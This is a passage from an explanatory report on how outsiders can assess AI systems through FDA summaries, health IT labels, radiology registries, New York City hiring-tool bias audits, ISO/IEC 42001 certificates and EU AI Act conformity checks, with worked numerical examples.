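These counts are probably too low. Lunde found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages and the papers through automated searches, so he could have missed trials that manufacturers ran but didn't link. Some devices also don't need such a trial. If software measures a heart chamber to save a technician ten minutes, a hospital may only need to know that the measurement is accurate. But even if the search had missed nine out of ten trials, three-quarters of the devices would still have none.

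Older figures suggest that summaries often omit basic facts about testing. The health news outlet STAT examined 161 AI products that the FDA authorised between 2012 and 2020. Public documents gave the amount of patient data used for validation for only 73 of them, the gender split for 13 and the racial make-up for seven, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Heuristic Biases, and the Optimization of Health Outcomes*. Today's list is ten times as long, so these shares may have changed. When the racial make-up is missing, a hospital with mostly Black patients can't tell whether anyone tested the device on Black patients.

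*A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the documentation for 14 healthcare AI products, rather than FDA summaries, against a transparency checklist covering intended use, development, ethics, validation and warnings for users. The best product scored 33.5 points, or 60.9% of the maximum, and the worst scored 3.5 points, or 6.4%.

| Information | Products that disclosed it, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What data the product takes in | 14 |
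| What it produces | 14 |
| Summary of the method | 7 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Number of training samples in each class | 5 |
| When the training data were collected | 3 |
| How people labelled the training data | 3 |

The four products without scientific publications scored lowest. A hospital should therefore also look for a journal article before concluding that a manufacturer has disclosed nothing about its training data.

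### Reading a summary as a hospital would

Suppose a hospital is considering buying software that looks for bleeding in head CT scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue. The product and its 510(k) summary are invented. The summary is better than many real ones would be because it describes the test set and gives both sensitivity and specificity.

| Question | What the hospital can read | What it can't check |
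|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | Name, manufacturer, submission number, "version 2.0" | Whether the vendor would install that version, and who else uses it |
| 2. Purpose and people | "Prioritises adult head scans. Not for diagnosis." | How many patients it affects, and whether other hospitals keep to the stated use |
| 3. Data | CT scans go in; the manufacturer trained the model on "scans from multiple sites" | Which sites, scanners and patients |
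| 4. Performance | Sensitivity 90% and specificity 90% on 400 scans, half of them with bleeding | Results by age, sex and type of scanner, and whether patients got treatment sooner |
| 5. Failures | Nothing, because the summary predates the sale | Faults since then, apart from any in the public records of recalls and adverse events |
| 6. Outside checks | The FDA reviewed the application | The manufacturer's test, because the scans are not public |

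The performance figures are useful only after adjusting for how common the condition is among a hospital's own patients. In the manufacturer's test, the software flagged 180 of the 200 scans with bleeding and 20 of the 200 without, so 90% of its flags were right. Our hospital does 10,000 head scans a year, and 5% of them show bleeding. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software would flag 450 of the 500 scans with bleeding and 950 of the 9,500 without, so only 32% of its 1,400 flags would be right.

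That may be acceptable, since a false flag here only changes the order of the queue. The hospital could work this out from the summary because it knew how often its own scans show bleeding, but it could not tell whether sensitivity would stay at 90% on its older scanners. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the software would miss 100 bleeds a year instead of 50.

If the vendor agrees, a hospital can test the software before paying for it by running a few hundred of its own past scans through it. This black-box test is a good way to check error rates. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional body, helps practices with such acceptance testing, according to Fornell's *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*.

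### The disappearing label for predictive tools

Software for patient records often includes predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital within weeks. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review, so they have no FDA summary.

Another federal office did require information about them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for record software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) calls the programme voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare schemes. Under a rule known as HTI-1, developers of certified software have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they offer since January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when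 the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule, describes what they cover:

- who built the tool and who paid for it;
- its intended use and the patients it is meant for;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data it learned from;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs;
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the attributes up to date. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label. They describe the tool's purpose, data and performance better than many FDA summaries do, but the developer writes them and only the software's users have a right to see them.

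ONC has now abolished the requirement. Its new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. In the end it removed 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still deleted the label. The rule also removes the duty to manage risks, and with it the federal checks on how developers watch for model drift, a gradual change in how well a tool works, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

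ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety falls under the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI at the proposal stage.

ONC is probably right that a doctor on a night shift won't read 31 facts about a sepsis alert. But a large majority of those who commented on the proposal opposed it, and some pointed out that the label's real readers are the hospital staff who buy software and check that it is safe. These staff need the information before the alert goes live, and again later to compare its results with what the vendor promised. ONC's appeal to the FDA is even weaker, because many of these tools don't go through FDA review.

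The projected savings don't settle the argument. The $1.55 billion figure is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7%, and the label accounts for only part of it because the figure covers the whole rule.

Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to take what the vendor offers.

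### Results from clinical use

A label or FDA summary written before sale cannot show how a tool performs after a hospital replaces its scanners. Wald, of the ACR, told Fornell that the college had increasingly realised that AI does not necessarily work in a medical practice as it did in pre-market testing.

In November 2024 the college launched Assess-AI, which ACR's *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry* (2024) describes as the world's first registry for monitoring imaging AI in clinical use. Unlike the FDA list, it collects data on what happens when radiologists use a product. For each exam it can record:

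- the AI's result;
- the radiologist's report, with the patient's identity removed;
- the radiologist's own assessment of how well the AI worked;
- the make of the scanner and technical settings, such as a magnet's field strength;
- the patient's demographic details.

The registry then compares the AI's results with the reports and tracks how often they agree. It also monitors the software version and compares each site with national figures and similar hospitals, according to ACR's *Assess*, a page for prospective members.

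Suppose the software and the radiologists at the invented hospital agree on 90% of scans until March and on 82% from April, when a new scanner arrives. The hospital can see from the registry that agreement on its old scanners hasn't changed. If other hospitals with the new model report the same drop, the software probably handles that scanner's images badly, and the vendor has to fix it. If they don't, the hospital should check its own settings first. The manufacturer could not have included these results in a summary written before the scanner existed.

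An AI's agreement with the radiologist is an imperfect measure of its accuracy. Both may miss the same small bleed, and a radiologist who has seen the AI's flag may be more likely to agree with it. A hospital would need later scans or the patient's eventual diagnosis to find errors that both made.

At first, only four health systems were fully live on the registry, with dozens more in the process of joining, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. Comparisons with similar hospitals mean little until enough of them take part. In 2026 the college published the registry's technical framework and approved its first practice guidance on installing and monitoring imaging AI, according to DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. Participating sites can share the registry's reports and dashboards with their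 own AI committees, but these are not publicly available for patients to consult.

Outsiders sometimes have to sue to find out how a system performs in use. Medicare is running a pilot in six states, called WISeR, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and released a second batch in October 2026. In the first three months, Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors without telling the public. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them.

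Out of every 100 requests, the AI left 38 unapproved, and the reviewers approved 22 of those, or 58%. That 58% is not necessarily an error rate, because the vendors may have designed the software to approve only clear cases and pass the rest to people. But part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denials, so patients have good reason to want a person to review any request the AI has not approved.

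## New York City's published bias audits of hiring tools

New York City requires employers to publish bias audit results by group for the software that screens their job applicants. FDA summaries of medical devices often lack a similar breakdown by patient group. The city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Because the audit summaries are public, researchers have studied how many employers publish one and how much the figures reveal.

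### What the law requires

The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021. It took effect on 1 January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers. The law covers tools that assess job applicants or candidates for promotion, if the job belongs to an office in the city. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, a category or a ranking. Even then, it counts only if the employer:

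- relies on the output alone,
- gives it more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite is outside the law, because those people haven't applied for a specific job.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has done a bias audit of it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit has been done.

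The employer then posts a summary in the jobs section of its website. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the summary to give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications or characteristics it assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

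### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward in the hiring process. The impact ratio compares that rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 40 of 200 women and 75 of 250 men get an interview after a tool screens them. The selection rates are 20% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67. The auditor also calculates ratios for seven racial and ethnic categories and for every combination of those categories with sex, for up to 23 ratios in all.

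Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. US federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In one of the department's examples, the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, based on just 12 women, three of whom scored well. If one more had scored well, the ratio would have been 0.44. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which in practice often means Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

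For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. Yet no woman gets an interview if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

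### What pooled data can hide

An auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use on candidates. These can come from several employers that use the same tool. Here is an invented example with two:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.63 |
| Employer B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.50 |
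| Both together | 36 of 120 (30%) | 52 of 120 (43%) | 1.00 |

Each employer favours men, but in the pooled figures women do better and men have a ratio of only 0.69. This happens because most of the women applied to employer A, which selects a large share of its applicants, while most of the men applied to employer B, which selects few. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A woman rejected by employer B could not tell from the pooled table that men there were twice as likely to be selected.

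The rule lets an employer rely on data pooled from several employers if it has never used the tool or if it gave the auditor its own records. It sets no minimum share of the pool that those records must make up. The employers also don't need to have used the tool for the same type of job, so a pool could mix warehouse staff with lawyers.

The drug company Pfizer, for instance, posted an audit report on a tool from the vendor HireVue. According to HireVue (2023), the analysts examined each employer's use of the tool separately, then combined the results for the report's tables. The analysts had therefore already calculated the employer-level results that would help an applicant to a particular company.

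These data rules matter because the accuracy of a fairness audit depends more on the amount of data than on access to the model, as Goyal and colleagues found. Cen and Alur point out that the city also lets auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence.

### How many employers have published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

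The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent their notices by email, or posted the report somewhere the students didn't find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others were required to.

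For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024, because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one position. Some organisations had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, leaving the earlier results available only to people who had saved a copy.

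About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit in the collection, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. This gap makes it unlikely that the published audits cover most of the tools New Yorkers encounter, but it doesn't measure non-compliance, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

### What the published audits contain

Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used historical data, 16% used test data, and 9% didn't make clear what they used. The rule allows test data when there is too little historical data for a meaningful audit, and the department sets no standards for it as long as the summary explains where it came from. One audit used a random-number function to generate applicants' scores, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither could show how the tool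 treats real people.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always for a racial group or a combination of race and sex. In the earlier study, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but that figure counts individual ratios, not audits. Both figures can be true, because an audit with 23 ratios falls in the 53% even if only one of them is below 0.8.

Missing information about applicants makes even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more applicants with this information missing than with it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Let *a* be the number of known applicants from a group, *s* the number of those whom the tool selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its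 true selection rate would lie between these limits:

*s* ÷ (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*a* + *x*)

The tool that selected 40 of 200 women and 75 of 250 men could also have assessed 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 250 women, or 16%, and the women's impact ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, it selected 90 of 250 women, or 36%, which is higher than the men's rate of 30%.

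If all the applicants whose group is unknown came from one group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

Readers often can't tell what an audit covers. Most audits (86%) omitted the date when the employer began using the tool, although the rule requires it. The job was unclear in 62%, which the rule permits. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers may explain the overlap, but an applicant to JetBlue can't find out how many of the people in the table applied there.

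Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors who worked under the law, and Gerchick and colleagues summarise the interviews. The auditors had serious trouble getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that a dishonest company could pick whichever data made its tool look fair.

### Two audit summaries from 2026

The accounting firm PwC (2026) published a summary of an audit completed on 21 May 2026. It answers the six questions as follows.

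| Question | What the summary gives | What an assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | PwC will use "the tool" from 17 June 2026 at the earliest. | Its name, vendor and version, and the offices that use it |
| 2. Purpose and people | The data record whether each application "passed". PwC supplied 95,715 records from about ten months. | The jobs involved, what happens after a pass, and how much weight recruiters give the result |
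| 3. Data | The dates and size of the audit data | What the tool takes in and what its makers trained it on |
| 4. Performance | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. The lowest ratio is 0.81, for Asian applicants. | Whether the tool picks people who do the job well, and results by age or disability |
| 5. Failures | Nothing | Known errors and complaints |
| 6. Outside checks | An "independent entity" performed the audit. | The auditor's name and access, and any way to test the tool |

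The fourth answer is the best, and much better than what most of the registers offer. It shows that 70% of 41,715 applications from Asian applicants passed, compared with 86% of 24,464 from white applicants. However, PwC had not yet deployed the tool at the time of the audit, and the figures come from PwC's "historic data". It is unclear from the summary whether they are the new tool's results on old applications or the results of PwC's previous selection method, in which case they would reveal nothing about the new tool.

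The summary also omits the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. The table for race covers 83,358 applications and leaves out 12,357 of the original records. The analysts removed some of these because they were incomplete or flagged for manual review, and others had no race listed. If about 800 of the omitted records belonged to Asian applicants who didn't pass, the ratio of 0.81 would drop below 0.8.

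BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) is longer and names both the auditor and the product, an AI interviewer from Eightfold that asks applicants questions aloud, transcribes their answers and scores the transcript. It has a different weakness, though, because Eightfold did the testing itself and BABL AI reviewed its methods and evidence.

The results for men and women come from real interviews, but there was too little data on race, so a language model played the candidates for that test. It used personas such as "anxious" and "evasive", and only the candidate's name indicated race. The impact ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1. Simulating candidates this way is a reasonable check of whether the scoring model reacts to names, but it would not detect a problem with accents, for instance if the software transcribed some applicants' speech badly and then gave the garbled answers low marks.

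BABL AI marked the audit "pass" in every category and warned readers about the synthetic interviews. The pass means that the testing met BABL AI's criteria, which allow a ratio below 0.8 if the company can justify it. The report says that the audit did not certify the product as free of bias.

### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department that enforces the law relies mostly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to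 take the complaint to the accused employer.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential ones, including some with the auditors' independence and the data. The recheck gave no information about employers that had published nothing, because researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having published audits.

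The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to direct complaints properly, to use the city's technology experts and to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has reported. That refusal is hard to defend, because an applicant who has received no notice usually doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

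In 2026 the department seems to have changed, but not the law. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner, and the mayor expanded the department's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The department's proposed new rules concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, so it is unclear how much of a priority hiring audits are.

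### Is a narrow audit better than none?

Defenders of the law can point out that nobody outside PwC would otherwise know the pass rate of its Asian applicants. *Null Compliance*, though otherwise critical, credits the law with making more information about hiring tools public and creating a market for auditors. Employers don't have to publish comparable figures for human recruiters, who may be just as biased. A fixed formula also lets researchers combine results from different companies, as Gerchick and colleagues did.

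Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) wrote *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* to help other cities and states write laws like New York City's while correcting its limits. They work for an audit firm that has built software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in such laws, but they also list problems with the law's metrics and data.

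The narrow metric does harm when companies overstate what it shows. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. A job seeker who believed that claim would be worse informed than one who had read nothing. Publishing the missing-data limits beside the ratios would reduce this risk with little extra work, since an auditor already has the numbers.

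The objection about coverage is harder to answer because two employers can use identical software, and only the one that gives its score more weight than any other criterion has to commission an audit. The employer decides whether it meets that test, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. PwC published its audit while reserving the right to argue that the law doesn't cover its tool, and BABL AI took no position on whether the law covers Eightfold's tool.

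Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are not covered. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.67 would be useful evidence for the plaintiffs. Employers with the worst results therefore have the most to gain from not publishing, so the published audits may make hiring tools in general look fairer than they are.

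Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a covered tool, and that the agency keep all the audits on a public page. This would preserve old reports and save researchers from having to search for audits. An employer that wrongly thought it was exempt would still be missing from the page, unless the city also required employers to register exemption claims, as the EU does with providers of AI systems in high-risk areas.

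## Certificates for AI management and AI products

Each of New York's bias audits covers one tool and one kind of harm. Certificates usually cover more, and readers easily misunderstand their scope. Some apply to how an organisation manages AI, and others to a particular product. A company can earn a management certificate even if no outsider has ever tested any of its products.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

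The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published in December 2023. An "AI management system" in this standard is a set of policies, roles and routines, not a piece of software. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), the sales page for an identical Australian edition, lists the chapters. In outline, an organisation has to:

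1. decide which of its activities the management system covers;
2. adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it;
3. assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and choose measures to deal with them;
4. provide the necessary resources, skills and records;
5. put the measures into practice and repeat the assessments;
6. monitor the results, audit itself and have management review the findings;
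7. correct whatever went wrong.

Annexes cover controls, which are specific measures on subjects such as data quality, testing, event logs and suppliers. The organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it applies.

ISO 42001 doesn't set a minimum accuracy. *Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026) explains that the standard doesn't regulate what AI systems produce or require particular technical methods. Manimbo is a managing principal at Schellman, which issues these certificates, and so has no obvious reason to understate what the standard does.

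Suppose the supplier of the invented city's fraud tool requires its staff to compare error rates between groups before each release. The staff find and record the gap between single parents and other honest claimants, and a manager accepts the risk. A careful auditor may ask why, but if the supplier never set a limit for such gaps, it has followed its own procedure and may well get its certificate.

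### How the audit works

A company hires a certification body, which must follow rules that include ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces many of the rules in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, including its risk assessment, and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the management system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch processes and read records. The required methods don't include testing the model, so an auditor could complete the audit without querying it.

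The auditors look only at a sample of the evidence and have to state this in their report. The company can ask to withhold source code or raw data as confidential. The certifier then has to decide whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the company grants suitable access. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the auditors get some outside-the-box access, but the amount varies and the public doesn't learn how much.

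Someone who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The company must first correct any major failure to meet the standard. For a minor failure, the certifier only has to accept the company's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have known faults. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out smaller surveillance audits in the first and second years, then a full audit before the certificate expires.

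Anyone can ask the certifier whether a certificate is valid, which standard and scope it covers, and which city and country the certified company is in. The company can have some of this information withheld in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons. Everything else, including the audit report, stays confidential unless the company publishes it.

### One company's certificate

Automation Anywhere, a Californian firm that sells software for automating business tasks, has published its certificate online. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) is two pages long and is valid from 21 October 2025 to 21 October 2028.

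| Question | What the certificate gives | What an assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | "All AI based automation software products" and services for customers, with two products named; the company's San Jose headquarters | The version of any product or model, and the customers who use it |
| 2. Purpose and people | Automation, including AI agents | What customers automate, and whom that affects |
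| 3. Data | The products use the company's own models and others that it gets through four named cloud services. | The names of the models, their training data and the data they take in |
| 4. Performance | Nothing | Any test result |
| 5. Failures | Nothing | Faults the auditors found, incidents and complaints |
| 6. Outside checks | A-LIGN's name, and an offer to confirm that the certificate is valid | The audit report, the statement of applicability and a way to test the products |

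The only version numbers on the certificate are those of the certificate itself and the statement of applicability. According to the small print, the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products are certified.

Buyers should read a certificate's scope most carefully. Because Automation Anywhere's scope covers "all" AI products, a new agent could fall within it on the day it launches, months before the next surveillance audit. The certificate held by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a narrower scope. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* refers buyers to the list of services on the certificate and warns that customers don't become certified by using them. The certificate covered four services when AWS announced it in November 2024, so customers could not rely on it for any other service.

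Some public listings omit the certificate's scope. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the standard and gives a date but doesn't specify which of Anthropic's activities the certificate covers. Anthropic says it makes the certificate available on a separate website, where customers can also request copies of its compliance documents.

### Who checks a product under the AI Act

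The EU's AI Act deals with individual systems. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE marking and, for most systems in the Annex III areas, registers the system in the EU database. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace this assessment. According to NABCB's checklist, a management audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

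Who does the checking depends on the type of system.

| High-risk system | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as facial recognition and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the official technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
| The other seven Annex III areas, including hiring, credit and benefits | The provider |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | Whoever has to check the product under that law |

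The European Commission's *Article 43* summarises the choice of assessment for biometric systems. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the system, a public supervisor replaces the commercial notified body.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps of a self-check that no outsider has to review before the system goes on sale. The provider verifies that its quality management meets the Act's rules, compares the technical documentation with the requirements for the system, and confirms that it designed and developed the system as the documents describe.

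The hypothetical fraud tool belongs to the benefits area, so its supplier could check it without an outside assessor. The Act doesn't specify how large a gap between single parents and other claimants is too large. The supplier would decide this for its own product, and a supervisor might never review the decision.

A buyer can often tell from the CE marking whether a notified body took part in the check. If one did, its identification number follows the letters "CE". Most hiring and benefits tools will have only the letters.

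The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), don't require manufacturers to get an outside check merely because a regulated product has a high-risk AI system as a safety component. Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow official standards. To use this option for a product with high-risk AI, a manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems.

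### The standards in late 2026

Much of this depends on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the EU's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

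CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a quality management standard, on 12 July 2026, and providers have been able to rely on it since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 concerns the organisation, so a provider that follows it can presume that its procedures are right, but not that its system is accurate or secure.

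The cybersecurity standard is further behind. Its draft went out for comment in May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the standard as unpublished, with a publication date in January 2027.

The work would probably have taken even longer without a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls "exceptional and temporary". It lets the committee skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. The committee then addresses any comments from the enquiry in the next version, so a weakness that an expert spots in the draft may remain in the published standard.

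Providers of hiring and benefits tools can go ahead without the missing standards because they may check their own tools with or without them. Providers of biometric systems must pay a notified body to check their systems until standards or the Commission's own common specifications cover all the requirements. The delay of the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives the committee about a year to finish the standards.

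### Trying to certify an emotion recognition system

Until the official standards are available, developers can use certification catalogues, which are long questionnaires about an AI system. One of the most detailed comes from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Developers who use it provide evidence on fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection.

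Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, applied a certification catalogue to RIOT, an art installation with a film whose plot changes with the emotions on a viewer's face. They chose RIOT because its emotion recognition software, EmoPy, was open and fairly well documented. The catalogue gave their assessment a useful structure, but it was cumbersome and slow to work through. Nobody maintained EmoPy any longer, so the researchers relied mostly on old documents and could not get faults corrected, although its former developers answered some questions.

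Catalogues can also be hard to obtain. Autischer and colleagues looked at another scheme, from the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz, whose authors had published only a summary of their catalogue. Outsiders can't use an unpublished catalogue or find out how strict it is.

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the software for a second attempt so that they could repair it. The model classifies faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. The rebuilt version of the original model was right about 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers considered this accuracy acceptable until they examined the probabilities the model assigned to its answers.

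For each face, the model divides 100% between the four emotions and picks the largest share. That largest share is its confidence. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads the probabilities:

entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four probabilities and ln is the natural logarithm. The entropy is 0 if the model assigns 100% to one emotion, and reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39, if it assigns 25% to each.

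The original model's confidence was about 27% and its entropy 1.38. A typical answer would have been about 27% anger and just over 24% for each of the other emotions. The model picked the right emotion twice as often as chance, but its probabilities were nearly useless. A designer could not have made the film ignore doubtful readings, because the model's confidence was low for every reading. Anyone with grey-box access would have quickly noticed this problem, which the accuracy figure alone does not show.

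The researchers then built a larger model, added training images, and labelled the faces by sex, race and age group to compare results.

| Measure | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The researchers concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. It is clearly a better model, but the accuracy threshold they used weakens the conclusion. They required at least 60% accuracy for the improved model, and the original would have failed that test on its documented accuracy alone, so the documents were less misleading than the study suggests.

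Higher confidence also doesn't mean higher reliability. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, answers with 79% confidence are right about 79% of the time. The improved model was right 68% of the time, so if both figures cover the same images, it went from underconfident to overconfident.

The fairness result is the clearest example of what can happen when developers certify their own work. Accuracy was above 68% for people under 70 but only 46% for older people. The researchers could not find more training images of older faces, but they passed the model because older people are not RIOT's main audience, though they say most other uses would require a fix first. An outside certifier might have accepted the same argument, but would have had less incentive to do so.

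The researchers left out the catalogue's other four subjects, partly because they lacked time. They stress that passing would not mean that a system complies with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics under the Act, so a company selling such a system would currently need a notified body.

### Newer schemes for products

Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework from the country's media and technology regulator, combines questions about a company's processes with software that runs technical tests on a model. Companies can test their own systems with it. It has no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that a system is free of risk or bias, so readers have to interpret the results themselves.

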